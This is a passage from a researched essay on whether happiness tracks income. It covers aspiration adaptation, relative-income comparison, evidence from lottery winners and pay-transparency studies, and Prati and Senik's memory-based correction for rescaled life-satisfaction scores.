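| 30 | 16.0 | 15.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

After 30 years the two societies are 12 units apart in circumstances but only one point apart in reported happiness. Most of that one-point gap appears in the first three years. Anyone who started surveying both societies in year 10 would find reported happiness flat in each for the next two decades.

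The score responds when the pace changes. If the improving society's progress stopped in year 30, its score would fall from 5.5 to about 5.0 within five or six years, although nobody would have lost anything. If its progress instead doubled to 0.4 a year, its score would settle at 6.0. If the declining society stopped getting worse, its score would rise to about 5.0, although its people would still be far worse off than their grandparents. In this model, happiness scores reveal changes in how fast life is improving or deteriorating, but not how good or bad it has become.

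Even the pace is hard to infer in practice. A score of 5.5 means steady improvement only if 5 is the score of people whose lives aren't changing, and nobody knows what that neutral score is in a real country. Scores also depend on how fast people adapt. With λ = 0.1, the two societies would eventually settle at 7 and 3, and they would take over twenty years to get most of the way.

The model fits the pattern described earlier, in which the link between growth and happiness is weaker over longer periods. Faster growth would raise scores for a few years, and then they would stay at the new level.

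The model also reproduces the second puzzle. In year 10, people in the improving society have circumstances of 12 and aspirations of 11.5. By those aspirations, they would rate their circumstances five years earlier (11) at 4.5 and those five years ahead (13) at 6.5, though they report about 5.5 in all three years. The one-point difference from the past is close to what Cantril's younger respondents gave. But those respondents expected their future rating to be about two points higher, so they must also have expected life to improve faster than it had. In the declining society, people would rate their past above their present. If people really do judge the past by their current aspirations, asking them to rate it would therefore reveal whether life is getting better or worse, which the flat scores don't show.

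The model does not easily explain why richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time. With complete adaptation, anyone whose income has been steady for long enough ends up at 5, rich or poor. Easterlin avoids this problem by assuming that everyone starts with the same aspirations, which then grow only as much as their own income does. Assuming that aspirations never fully catch up with income also avoids it.

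Suppose aspirations adjust to only 90% of any change in circumstances since year 0, so the effect of the remaining 10% persists. After 30 years of growth, circumstances have improved by 6 units, which permanently adds 0.6 points to the score. The growing society's score rises quickly at first, then by 0.02 points a year, and reaches about 6.05. The declining society ends at about 3.95, so the gap is 2.1 points, twice as large as under complete adaptation.

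As calculated earlier, a drift this slow takes years to distinguish from chance. But it adds up over decades, so if adaptation is even slightly incomplete, a long enough series should show which society is improving.

### How much of a raise do aspirations take back?

Easterlin wrote in 2001 that there was virtually no systematic work on how aspirations change, and he assembled what evidence he could. In a 1976 survey, American high school seniors rated how important it was to them to have each of twelve expensive goods, such as a car, a house or a stereo. Those who planned to attend a four-year college and those who didn't both rated an average of 4.5 goods as extremely or quite important. This supports his assumption that people start with similar aspirations, although students from richer families may have had a bigger house in mind.

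For older people, he used polls from 1978 and 1994 that asked which of ten such goods belonged to "the good life" and which ones the respondent owned. Over those years the average number of goods changed as follows:

| Age in 1978 | Schooling | Change in goods wanted | Change in goods owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | More than high school | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| 18–29 | High school or less | +1.0 | +1.1 |
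| 30–44 | More than high school | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| 30–44 | High school or less | +0.9 | +0.4 |

In the younger group, the number of goods people wanted grew nearly as fast as the number they owned, and in the older group it grew faster. Better-educated people, whose incomes rose more, also had a larger increase in the number of goods they wanted. But counting goods ignores their price and quality, and the direct link between income and the number of goods wanted is weak. In the younger group, the correlation rose only from −0.01 to 0.08.

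The best support for full adaptation comes from the sociologist Lee Rainwater, whom Easterlin cites in a footnote. Between 1950 and 1986, the income that Americans thought they needed to get along rose in the same proportion as actual income per person.

From the early 1970s, Bernard van Praag and other economists of the Leyden school asked people what monthly income they would consider very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good and very good for their own household. People with higher incomes named higher amounts, a pattern the group called "preference drift". Someone who expects a raise judges it by their present idea of a good income, but once they have the money, that idea moves up. The group found that this drift removes about 60% of the welfare gain the person had expected.

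The Leyden researchers did not compare these answers with people's reported satisfaction. Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, did so for Switzerland. He used interviews from 1992 to 1994, with complete answers from 4,462 people, who rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. They also stated what household income they would consider "sufficient" in their circumstances, which he took as their aspiration level. Holding family, age, health, work and other characteristics constant, he estimated:

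life satisfaction = 0.426 × ln(income) − 0.384 × ln(aspiration level) + other factors

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling a household's income while its aspirations stay the same therefore adds about 0.30 points, and doubling its aspirations while its income stays the same takes away about 0.27. If both double, the two effects nearly cancel and leave a gain that Stutzer could not distinguish from zero. This fits Easterlin's theory well, because it means that satisfaction depends on the ratio between what people have and what they aspire to.

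But Stutzer found that aspirations did not keep up with income. A household with 10% more income named a "sufficient" income only 4.2% higher. Separate Swiss data, which matched household incomes in 1999 with the minimum incomes people named in 2000, gave a figure of 4.5%.

Aspirations also depend on other people's incomes. In communities where the average income was 10% higher, people's aspirations were 1.9% higher, and the effect was stronger among those in contact with their neighbours. Some of this effect may reflect higher living costs in rich communities. Together with the effect of people's own income, it implies that aspirations would rise by about 6% if everyone in a community became 10% richer. By Stutzer's estimates, doubling everyone's income would then raise life satisfaction by roughly 0.14 points, about half as much as if aspirations stayed the same.

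That equals the gain that Easterlin and O'Connor's Gallup estimate implies for a doubling of income. The match may be a coincidence, since one figure comes from one rich country at a single point in time and the other from trends in 96 countries. Still, an effect of that size would be easy to miss in a national average over a few decades.

Stutzer's estimate has weaknesses. Unhappy people may name a higher income because they imagine that more money would help, in which case the unhappiness causes the aspiration. When he left out the 137 people with scores below 5, the effect of aspirations shrank by about 40%, though it remained statistically significant. When he tried to isolate the part of people's aspirations that came from the wealth of their community, the estimated effect was larger but too imprecise to settle the question. The average "sufficient" income was also well below the average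 actual income, about 4,400 francs a month compared with 5,650, so people seem to have answered with something closer to what they need than to what they hope for.

If rising aspirations offset only 40% to 60% of a raise, happiness should rise noticeably with growth. In the invented model, aspirations that followed 60% of each change would leave a permanent gain of 2.4 points after 30 years, not a flat trend. Full adaptation shows up only in figures for whole societies, such as Rainwater's. This may be because, as noted earlier, comparing people in a single year cannot reveal a rise in standards that they all share. Using a two-wave panel, van de Stadt, Kapteyn and van de Geer (1985) ruled out that satisfaction depends on absolute income alone, but could not tell whether it is completely or only partly relative.

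Standards may also rise faster than people's circumstances. The economist Betsey Stevenson has documented that women's life satisfaction fell over the last few decades while their economic outcomes improved, and that it fell among both working and stay-at-home mothers. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, suggests that the cause may be new social norms that women should have both a successful career and a successful family. If so, the standards that rise need not be about income.

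### Do people who receive money stay happier?

Another way to test for adaptation is to ask people who received money by chance how satisfied they are years later. If aspirations catch up completely, the gain in satisfaction should disappear. Marinescu argues that more income alone does not necessarily raise wellbeing in the long run, citing a randomised trial of a guaranteed income by Miller and colleagues (2024). The evidence from lottery winners is more favourable.

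The best-known lottery study, by Brickman and colleagues (1978), compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas. The winners were not significantly happier, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a real effect. Three later studies in Sweden and Britain found gains in mental health, but mostly from small prizes, averaging under $9,000. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, calculate that these studies were also too imprecise to be informative. The earlier Swedish study had only about a 6.5% chance of detecting an effect of realistic size, so a significant result from it was likely to be a large overestimate.

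Their own study is much larger. In 2016 they surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw, and 3,362 of them, or 69%, replied. They compared only players who had had the same chance of winning each prize. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with four people of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets in the same draw and did not win a large prize. Most of the useful comparisons involved prizes between $100,000 and $800,000. They published their analysis plan before seeing the answers, and the invitation letter did not mention lotteries.

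For each $100,000 won after tax, life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Spread over 20 years, though, the prize is worth only about $6,000 a year, compared with the $47,000 that the typical household in the sample had to spend. On that basis, the effect was about as large as the difference in life satisfaction between people in the sample whose incomes differed by that amount. Lindqvist and colleagues' estimate for log income implies that doubling a household's income would add roughly half a point, more than the 0.3 points that Oparina and colleagues found for individuals.

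The gain did not fade. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, slightly more than in the whole sample. Under complete adaptation with λ = 0.4, less than half a percent of the original gain would have remained by then. People who won in the 1990s may differ from later winners in other ways, and the study may have missed some early adaptation because it surveyed nobody within five years of winning. But these results are hard to reconcile with people getting fully used to having more money.

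Lindqvist and colleagues also asked people how happy they were, and measured their mental health with a standard questionnaire about recent emotions. The effects on both were less than half as large as the effect on life satisfaction, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. A lasting gain in wealth seems to have improved how winners judged their lives much more than how they felt from day to day.

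Satisfaction with personal finances rose the most, by 0.067 standard deviations per $100,000 won, and seems to explain most of the effect on overall life satisfaction. It was also the only one of the four measures that was lower among people who had won longer ago. This could mean that aspirations, at least about money, were catching up, or that winners had spent part of the prize. Earlier studies of the same population found that winners spend their prizes slowly, over more than a decade.

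I think the Swedish evidence is strong against the view that people's own past income sets their aspirations, so that no gain in wellbeing lasts. It is weaker against Easterlin's claim about whole societies, because a lottery win makes one household richer while its neighbours, colleagues and friends stay as they were. The winner's surroundings therefore give little reason to expect more from life. Economic growth makes all of them richer together, which could raise their expectations more.

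Prati and Senik describe a study by Stillman and colleagues (2015) that compared successful and unsuccessful applicants in a lottery for migration to New Zealand. The successful applicants moved and earned much more in real terms. They rated their position as higher than before the move, but they did not report higher wellbeing than the applicants who stayed behind. Higher aspirations in a richer country would explain this result, but the researchers thought the migrants had started to use the survey scale differently.

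## Does happiness depend on what other people earn?

The Swedish lottery winners stayed more satisfied, while the migrants to New Zealand, where high pay is common, reported no gain. Both results make sense if people judge their income against the incomes of those around them.

O'Connor points out that this kind of comparison could in theory produce both halves of the Easterlin paradox, even if nobody adapted to their own past income. At any one time, people with high incomes are more satisfied because they earn more than others. As the economy grows, everyone else gets richer too, so nobody gains relative to others or feels better off.

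### The arithmetic of comparison

Economists often write the idea like this:

satisfaction = α × ln(own income) − β × ln(average income)

Here α is how much a person gains from a higher income of their own, and β is how much they lose when the average rises. The same formula can also take this form:

satisfaction = (α − β) × ln(own income) + β × ln(own income ÷ average income)

Clark, Frijters and Shields used a version of the second form in their 2008 review, *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*. This form separates the effect of a person's income regardless of what others earn (α − β) from the effect of earning more than others (β).

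To get a national figure, average the first formula over everyone in the country. When incomes are unequal, the average of ln(income) is lower than ln(average income), because logarithms give less weight to the extra money of the rich. The gap between the two is a measure of inequality called the mean log deviation, which is zero when everyone earns the same. That gives:

average satisfaction = (α − β) × ln(average income) − α × (mean log deviation)

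If α and β are equal, the first term disappears and average satisfaction depends only on inequality. The table shows what happens to ten people when α = β = 1. They all start with an income of 1 in every row except the last.

| Change in incomes | Average income | Change in average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| All ten double | 1 → 2 | 0 |
| All ten halve | 1 → 0.5 | 0 |
| Nine stay the same, one rises to 11 | 1 → 2 | −0.45 |
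| Nine stay the same, one falls to 0.1 | 1 → 0.91 | −0.14 |
| Nine earn 1 throughout, one falls from 11 to 1 | 2 → 1 | +0.45 |

In the third row, average income doubles, just as it does when everyone's income doubles. But nine people now earn half the average, so each person's satisfaction falls by ln 2, or 0.69, while the tenth person's rises by 1.70. Average satisfaction across all ten falls by 0.45.

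Gains and losses that everyone shares, whether from AI or anything else, don't change average satisfaction. Unequal ones do, but the direction of the change can be misleading. In the last row, average satisfaction rises although the country has lost half its income.

This assumes people compare themselves with the mean. If they looked at the median earner instead, nine people in the third row would notice no change, and average satisfaction would rise by 0.24 because of the tenth. If satisfaction rose in proportion to a person's rank, no change in incomes could move the average, because whenever one person climbs, others drop.

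### Evidence from neighbours, colleagues and tax records

To estimate β, researchers need people with similar incomes whose comparison groups earn different amounts, or who know different amounts about what others earn.

*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2005) matched American survey responses with average earnings in the respondents' local areas, each with at least 100,000 residents. Among people with the same income, those in higher-earning areas were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equally large fall in a person's own income, so β was close to α.

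Because the survey interviewed the same people more than once, Luttmer could check whether less happy people tend to move to rich areas, or whether people there define happiness differently. Neither explained the result. Higher living costs could also explain it, since the same salary buys less in a rich area. Luttmer thinks the most likely explanation is that people care about relative consumption, but he calls the evidence suggestive.

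An experiment at the University of California comes closer to isolating the effect of comparison. In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper launched a website where anyone could look up the pay of any state employee. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of employees at three campuses to tell them about the site. A few days later they surveyed all the employees and compared those they had emailed with those they hadn't.

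The email raised the share who had used the website from 19% to almost 50%. On one campus, where Card and colleagues asked what people had looked up, 87% of the new users had checked the pay of coworkers in their own department. Nobody's pay had changed, so any effect on satisfaction came from the information alone.

Among people paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and work by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. People paid above the median were no more satisfied than before. The effects were concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter of each department and depended more on a person's rank than on the size of the pay gap.

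The average effect on satisfaction across all employees was too small to distinguish from zero. A university that tracked only average satisfaction could have missed a drop among its lowest-paid staff.

These estimates compare everyone who received the email with everyone who didn't, but the email led only a minority of recipients to open the website. If the email affected only those recipients, its effect on them would be about 3.6 times as large. They probably cared more about pay than other employees did, so Card and colleagues treat the larger figure as an upper limit for employees in general.

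Only about 20% of employees answered the survey, and the email reduced the response rate by about four percentage points. A placebo email about the pay of top administrators reduced it by a similar amount, which suggests that people were tired of emails rather than upset by what they had learned. A bigger limitation is that the survey measured job satisfaction within days of the email, so we can't tell from it whether people were less satisfied with their lives a year later.

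Norway's tax records had long been open to the public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so anyone could see anyone else's income. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) uses surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare richer and poorer Norwegians before and after the change. The gap in happiness between them grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Both gaps widened mainly among people with good internet access, as one would expect if the online records were the cause.

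The Norwegian result is about the happiness gap between richer and poorer people, and the national average could have stayed almost the same. In the formula, stronger comparison raises α and β by the same amount, so richer people gain roughly what poorer people lose, apart from a small net loss that depends on how unequal incomes are.

### The Dutch lottery

*The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2008) seems to contradict all this. It studied the Dutch Postcode Lottery, which each week picks a postcode, with 19 households on average, and gives cash and a new BMW to everyone there who bought a ticket. In a typical winning postcode, about a third of households receive a prize worth around eight months' income, and their neighbours get nothing. Six months later the neighbours were no less happy, but the winners were no happier either.

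The null result for winners suggests that the study could not have detected an effect on neighbours. A household that spread eight months' income over 20 years would be about 3% richer each year. By Oparina and colleagues' figure of 0.3 points for a doubling of income, that would raise its happiness by about 0.01 points. Since a third of households won, the postcode's average income would rise by about 1%, and the neighbours' happiness would fall by less than 0.01 points. Even if the winners spent everything in the first year and β equalled α, it would fall by only about 0.09 points. With 2,011 respondents rating their happiness from 1 to 10, the study could easily have missed a fall of that size.

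The neighbours did spend more on cars and on renovating the outside of their homes. In the version published in 2011, Kuhn and colleagues describe the effect on cars among the winners' next-door neighbours. Most people who won a BMW sold it, so the neighbours were not simply copying the prize. Other people can see cars and house fronts, which fits the idea of keeping up, although a neighbour's new car could also remind people that they need one.

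### When other people's success raises hopes

Learning that others earn more can make people feel better. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this to being stuck in a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, drivers in the stopped lane feel better at first, because they expect their own lane to move soon. If it doesn't, they become angry.

Card and colleagues tested a version of this idea. If employees treat their colleagues' pay as a sign of what they could earn themselves, seeing it on the website should have pleased the lowest paid and disappointed the highest paid. The researchers found no sign of this.

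Other studies have found hope to be stronger than envy. Clark, Kristensen and Westergård-Nielsen (2009) reported that Danish workers were more satisfied with their jobs when others in the same workplace earned more. Senik (2004) found that Russians in the 1990s were more satisfied when people like them had higher incomes. The Russian economy was changing so quickly that other people's incomes may have been one of the few guides to what they could earn. California's lowest-paid university staff perhaps had less reason to expect to catch up.

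β therefore probably reflects both envy, which raises it, and hope, which lowers it. Where hope is stronger, β is negative, and growth would raise happiness by more than the effect of people's own incomes alone. But hope probably fades if people's own incomes don't rise too. A country could become happier in the early years of a boom and lose the gain later without anyone's income falling.

### How strong is comparison?

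The share of a change that the average hides depends on the ratio of β to α, and several of the estimates already described imply a value for it.

| Evidence | β as a share of α |
|---|---|
| Luttmer, American local areas | about 100% |
| Stutzer, Swiss communities | about 30% |
| Perez-Truglia, Norway | at least about 20% |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, long-run trends | 50–80% |
| Veenhoven and his co-authors, long-run trends | 20–25% |

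The Swiss figure combines Stutzer's estimates of how people's aspirations depend on their own and their community's income, and of how aspirations affect life satisfaction. The Norwegian figure includes only the comparison that the online records added, so the full ratio should be higher.

For the last two rows, α is the 0.3 points that individuals gain from doubling their income, and α − β is the gain that each study's trend implies when a whole country's income doubles. This calculation attributes the entire difference between the two gains to comparison, so β is too high if adaptation or pollution explains part of it. The ratios are also rough because the surveys used different questions and scales.

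Estimates from studies other than Luttmer's suggest that β is probably smaller than α. If so, growth that everyone shares raises average happiness, but by less than differences between individuals would predict.

A smaller β also changes the example in which one person out of ten gets all the growth. On a scale where doubling one's income adds 0.3 points, the average falls by 0.2 points if β equals α, and rises by 0.1 if people don't compare at all. If β is about 35% of α, close to the Swiss estimate, the average doesn't move, because nine people each lose about 0.1 points and the tenth gains 0.9. So even very unequal growth can leave average happiness flat. Even the largest fall, 0.2 points, would be only slightly more than the margin of error between two national surveys of 1,000 people.

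### Who counts as other people?

People differ in whom they compare their pay with, even within one university. For administrative and support staff, Card and colleagues found that learning about others' pay had larger effects when pay was measured against the department rather than the whole campus. For professors, the campus seemed to matter more. Professors paid below the campus median became less satisfied, and those above it became more satisfied. This was the only case in which learning about others' pay made anyone happier. In a European survey that Clark and Senik analysed, people most often said they compared their income with their colleagues'.

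O'Connor, following Easterlin, notes that these groups also change when people move home or change their education or job. Someone who is promoted and moves to a wealthier suburb may no longer earn more than the people around her. Studies that follow people through their careers could therefore understate how much relative income matters to them, unless researchers know whom those people compare themselves with at each stage.

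As Sacks and colleagues argued, comparison with fellow citizens does not explain why rich countries are happier than poor ones. People might also compare themselves with foreigners, which would make rich countries happier because they are ahead. Any country that grew faster than the rest of the world would then also become happier, by the same amount per doubling of relative income. Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates of that effect are 0.07 and 0.14 points, well below the 0.4 points per doubling found between countries, while their critics' estimates are about 0.24. Cross-border comparison therefore fits the critics' data better than Easterlin's. This may be why O'Connor instead attributes the gap between countries to the early social policies of the first industrial nations. Comparison would then explain only differences within countries and the flat trend over time.

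Media may still be widening the group that people compare themselves with. In communist East Germany, West German television reached most of the country but not the area around Dresden. The economists Walter Hyll and Lutz Schneider (2013) used this difference to study material aspirations, and found that watching television was associated with higher ones. However, higher aspirations don't necessarily lower satisfaction by much.

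Social media might have a similar effect, since people mostly post about their holidays and successes. The international pattern does not fit this explanation well, because young people's ladder scores fell sharply in four English-speaking countries but rose in most others.

If seeing a stream of wealthy strangers led people to overestimate the average income by half, their satisfaction would fall by up to 0.18 points on the same scale (with β equal to α), even though nobody had become poorer. The British statistics office could record this fall in average satisfaction but find nothing in the figures for income, health or employment to explain it.

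## Do people change what a score of 7 out of 10 means?

Adaptation and comparison lower people's scores by making them feel less satisfied. Rising standards could also lower scores without changing how people feel, if people gradually expect more of a life before they rate it 7.

The economist Angus Deaton suspected in 2008 that scores on the Cantril ladder change meaning as a society gets richer, because "the best possible life for you" then means something better. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman at first thought that citizens of different countries adapt to their level of prosperity, but came to think that they do not.

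### Two explanations for the same scores

Prati and Senik describe the hedonic treadmill and rescaling as two places where standards can enter an answer. Let *c* stand for a person's circumstances, *a* for their standards, *h* for latent satisfaction and *f* for the step that turns a feeling into a number:

- hedonic treadmill: score = *f*(*h*(*c*, *a*))
- rescaling: score = *f*(*h*(*c*), *a*)

In the treadmill account, higher standards make people less satisfied. In the rescaling account, satisfaction depends only on circumstances, and higher standards make people choose a lower number for the same feeling.

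The treadmill and rescaling explanations can give very different results for the invented improving society in the aspiration model, where people reported 5.5 after 30 years. If the treadmill explanation is right, they also feel 5.5. If rescaling is right, they feel as people with the standards of year 0 would in the new circumstances, which gives 5 + (16 − 10) = 11.

| | Score, year 0 | Score, year 30 | Latent satisfaction, year 30: treadmill | Latent satisfaction, year 30: rescaling |
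|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving society | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Declining society | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −1 |

A figure of 11 means a life better than the best people could imagine in year 0, and −1 means a life worse than the worst they could imagine then. The scores are the same in both columns, so nobody could tell from them alone which explanation was right.

The same difficulty is why the scores of the migrants to New Zealand fit either explanation.

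A flat average hides a gain in satisfaction only if people rescale, meaning that they now need to feel more satisfied to answer 7. If rising aspirations have instead kept people from feeling more satisfied (the hedonic treadmill), the average misses a gain only if welfare includes more than felt satisfaction.

### Using memory to correct the scale

In 1959 Hadley Cantril's team asked Americans where they stood on the ladder, and the average answer was 6.58. In 1964 Gallup asked a new sample where they stood now and where they had stood five years earlier. Their average answers were 6.81 for 1964 and 5.92 for 1959.

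Americans had therefore rated 1959 twice, once at the time and once looking back. Prati and Senik assume that people remember roughly how satisfied they were but rate it on the scale they use today. On that assumption, the drop from 6.58 to 5.92 mostly measures how much stricter the scale had become.

The scale can change in two ways. It can shift, so that the worst and best possible lives both improve by *k* points, or it can stretch, so that the distance between them becomes *d* times as long. The reported scores are then:

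- score now = (*h* now − *k*) / *d*
- remembered score = (*h* then − *k*) / *d* − *m*

In the starting year, *k* is 0 and *d* is 1. If the scale shifts up by 2, a person with a latent satisfaction of 8 reports 6. If it stretches by 10% instead, they report 7.3. The last term, *m*, is memory bias, the amount by which people underrate their past even when the scale has not changed.

To estimate *m*, Prati and Senik interviewed about 1,600 Americans twice in January 2024, two weeks apart. In the second interview, people also rated their life as of two weeks before. The meaning of the scale can hardly have changed in that time, yet these remembered ratings were 0.12 points lower than the ones people had originally given. In an unpublished dataset by the researcher Farid Anvari, the gap was 0.13 points for Western countries but more than 0.4 for South Africa.

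Combining the two formulas gives the change in latent satisfaction:

*h* now = *h* then + *d* × (score now − remembered score − *m*)

This still leaves three unknowns (*h*, *k* and *d*) and only two observed scores. Prati and Senik therefore calculate the result twice, once assuming that the scale only shifted and once assuming that it only stretched. For the step from 1959 to 1964:

| | Scale only shifts | Scale only stretches |
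|---|---|---|
| Change in the scale | 6.58 − 5.92 − 0.12 = 0.54 points up | 6.58 / (5.92 + 0.12) = 1.09 times as long |
| Latent satisfaction in 1964, on the 1959 scale | 6.81 + 0.54 = 7.35 | 6.81 × 1.09 = 7.42 |

The reported score rose by 0.23 points in those five years, and the corrected score rose by about 0.8. Prati and Senik repeat the step for each later period and call the resulting series the M-LINE.

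Their April 2026 working paper has a sign error that affects anyone repeating the calculation. Equation 15, the formula for a scale that only shifts, adds the memory term instead of subtracting it, which would give 7.59 for 1964. The formula for a scale that only stretches, the paper's results table and the slides Prati and Senik presented in October 2024 all treat the bias the other way. Over the whole American series, the wrong sign would add about two points.

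### The corrected scores

Gallup kept asking Americans both questions until 2008. Prati and Senik combined these polls, some only recently digitised, into ten five-year periods. They did a similar calculation for Germany, France and Ukraine.

| Country and years | Reported score | Corrected, scale only shifts | Corrected, scale only stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1959–63 to 2004–08 | 6.59 → 7.11 | 6.59 → 12.68 | 6.59 → 17.21 |
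| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 → 7.69 | 7.30 → 6.71 | 7.30 → 6.71 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 → 6.72 | 6.72 → 6.61 | 6.72 → 6.61 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 → 4.67 | 4.66 → 2.66 | 4.66 → 3.26 |

Americans' latent satisfaction roughly doubled if the scale only shifted, and rose about 2.5 times if it only stretched. Over the same years, GDP per person almost tripled, and an index that combines it with life expectancy, schooling and democracy rose by half. The small rise in the reported American score mostly coincides with switches between Gallup surveys, and Prati and Senik see no clear trend within any single survey. The correction does not depend on those switches, because each step compares two answers the same people gave in the same interview.

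One American entry looks wrong. For 1998, the paper's table lists a current score of 7.10, a remembered score of 5.70 and a difference of 0.40, but 7.10 minus 5.70 is 1.40. The corrected series uses 1.40, and no other year has a gap larger than 1.03. If 0.40 is right, the corrected score for 2004–08 falls to about 11.7 with a shifting scale and 14.7 with a stretching one, though the rise is still very large.

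In Europe the correction lowers the scores. Average life satisfaction in Germany and France was slightly higher in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in 2019. In 75% of the countries Gallup surveyed, scores in 2020 were also statistically equal to or higher than in 2017–2019, even though major depression and anxiety disorders rose by about a quarter worldwide. But in 2022 German respondents remembered 2020 as much worse than the years before, and the corrected score falls by 0.6 points. Prati and Senik think people lowered their idea of the best possible life during lockdown, so a modest life seemed closer to the top of the scale.

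Ukrainians gave their lives almost the same score in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But those interviewed in 2023 put their 2018 position at 6.56, far above the 4.66 that Ukrainians reported at the time. When corrected for this difference, the score falls by 1.4 or 2.0 points from 2018 to 2023, depending on the assumption used. Ukraine's economy grew by 5.3% in 2023, so the corrected series does not simply follow GDP.

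Both puzzles have other explanations. Easterlin and O'Connor (2023) attributed the flat European scores in the pandemic to the dates when pollsters collected them. Coupe and Obrizan (2016), who studied the earlier fighting in Ukraine, found that the war's effect on happiness varied by region. Reported scores in Ukraine also responded somewhat to events. According to Prati and Senik, they rose by half a point during the pandemic and returned to their old level after the invasion.

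Still, rescaling seems more convincing here than it does for American prosperity. If the treadmill explained their scores, Ukrainians under bombardment would have lowered their aspirations until they really felt as satisfied as in 2018. It is easier to believe that they felt worse and that a 5 had come to mean a lower level of satisfaction.

### How far to trust the correction

Prati and Senik regard the reported series and the corrected one as two extremes, since the first assumes no rescaling and the second assumes no adaptation. They think the truth lies somewhere between, and they do not claim to have shown that rescaling is the cause.

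The corrected score would also rise in a society where nobody rescaled. Suppose everyone in the improving society judges the past by today's aspirations, as Easterlin proposed. Their circumstances improve by one unit every five years, so they rate their lives five years ago one point below their lives now. Over 30 years, six such gaps raise the corrected score from 5 to 11, although by assumption people feel almost the same as at the start.

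In that society, the M-LINE would accurately reflect people's circumstances but not their feelings. People's ratings of the past therefore cannot show which of the two explanations is correct.

The American calculation also depends heavily on the memory bias being constant. The estimate of 0.12 comes from a gap of two weeks, but the calculation applies it to gaps of five years. Prati and Senik tested the assumption with income, which has no shifting scale. They asked 557 British people what they had earned one and two years earlier and compared the answers with what the same people had said at the time. The average error was the same for both years.

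That is reassuring about income, but people may remember a salary better than a mood. They may also believe that life generally gets better, and so rate the past lower the longer ago it was. By the figures in the American table, a bias of 0.8 points over five years would remove the entire gain found with a shifting scale (0.7 if the smaller figure for 1998 is correct). Prati and Senik tried values up to 0.6, and the series still rose.

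The bias does seem to vary in the French data. In 2020 French respondents rated their lives at 6.72 and remembered 2019 as 6.72 too, so the corrected fall that year comes entirely from the allowance for memory bias. A year later they rated 2021 at 6.55 and remembered 2020 as 5.96, which gives a corrected rise of about half a point. Together, these changes would make the French 0.4 points more satisfied in 2021, the second year of the pandemic, than in 2019, which is hard to believe. It is more likely that 2020 looked worse in hindsight, once people thought of it as the lockdown year. The German estimate may have the same weakness, because all the German memories of 2020 date from 2022.

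The size of the American gain is another reason for doubt. If the scale only stretched, the average American in 2004–08 would have scored 17.2 on the 1959 ladder, whose top rung, 10, was the best life people could then imagine. On the 2004–08 ladder, the average American of 1959 would have scored 2.7, or 1.0 if the scale only shifted, which is close to the worst possible life. Income cannot explain much of this gain. At Oparina and colleagues' figure of 0.3 points per doubling, the near-tripling of GDP per person would add about 0.4 points, or about 1 point if each of today's points is worth 2.4 of the old ones. Health, schooling and political freedom would have to add at least five more points.

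If the scale had become 2.4 times as long while people's actual satisfaction stayed equally varied, the spread of their scores would also have shrunk by more than half. The standard errors in the American table imply that the standard deviation fell only from roughly 2.3 points in 1959 to 1.8 or 1.9 in 2006–2008. Either the scale stretched much less than that, or Americans' actual satisfaction became almost twice as unequal. A mild stretch would fit these figures, and it might also partly explain why Clark, Flèche and Senik found fewer very low and very high scores in countries that had grown richer.

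### Do the corrected scores fit people's lives better?

Prati and Senik also tested the method on individuals. In a German panel from the mid-1980s, people rated their satisfaction each year and also rated the year before. Events such as marriage and unemployment explained 1.1% of the variation in year-to-year changes in reported scores. They explained 1.5% of the variation in corrected changes assuming the scale stretched, and 2.2% assuming it shifted. In a British online panel of 990 people in 2023–24, events explained about 3% of the variation in reported changes and 10–11% of the variation in corrected changes.

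The corrected scores also correlated more strongly with answers to a direct question about whether people were more or less satisfied than a year ago (0.53 to 0.60, against 0.34 for the uncorrected scores). In the German data, they better predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year, but not who would find work.

Part of this advantage may have nothing to do with rescaling. When the scale only shifts, the corrected change is the current score minus the remembered score, minus the memory bias. People give both scores in the same interview and probably in the same mood. The ordinary change compares interviews a year apart, so a bad day at either one adds noise. People may also infer how satisfied they were last year from what has happened since, which would also strengthen the link with events.

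The results for particular events in the German panel are mixed. The figures below are the estimated effects on satisfaction in the year of the event, in points on the 0–10 scale.

| Event | Reported score | Corrected, scale only shifts | Corrected, scale only stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving unemployment | +0.92 | +1.04 | +1.92 |
| Becoming unemployed | −0.84 | −0.74 | −0.50 |
| Having a child | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
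| New disability | −0.14 | −0.15 | +0.09 |
| Death of a spouse | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.04 |

If people lower their standards after a misfortune, as the Ukrainian case suggests, the correction should make the effect of unemployment look worse, but both versions make it look milder. For disability, none of the three estimates differs from zero at the usual 5% level, so the panel provides little evidence on whether disabled people rescale.

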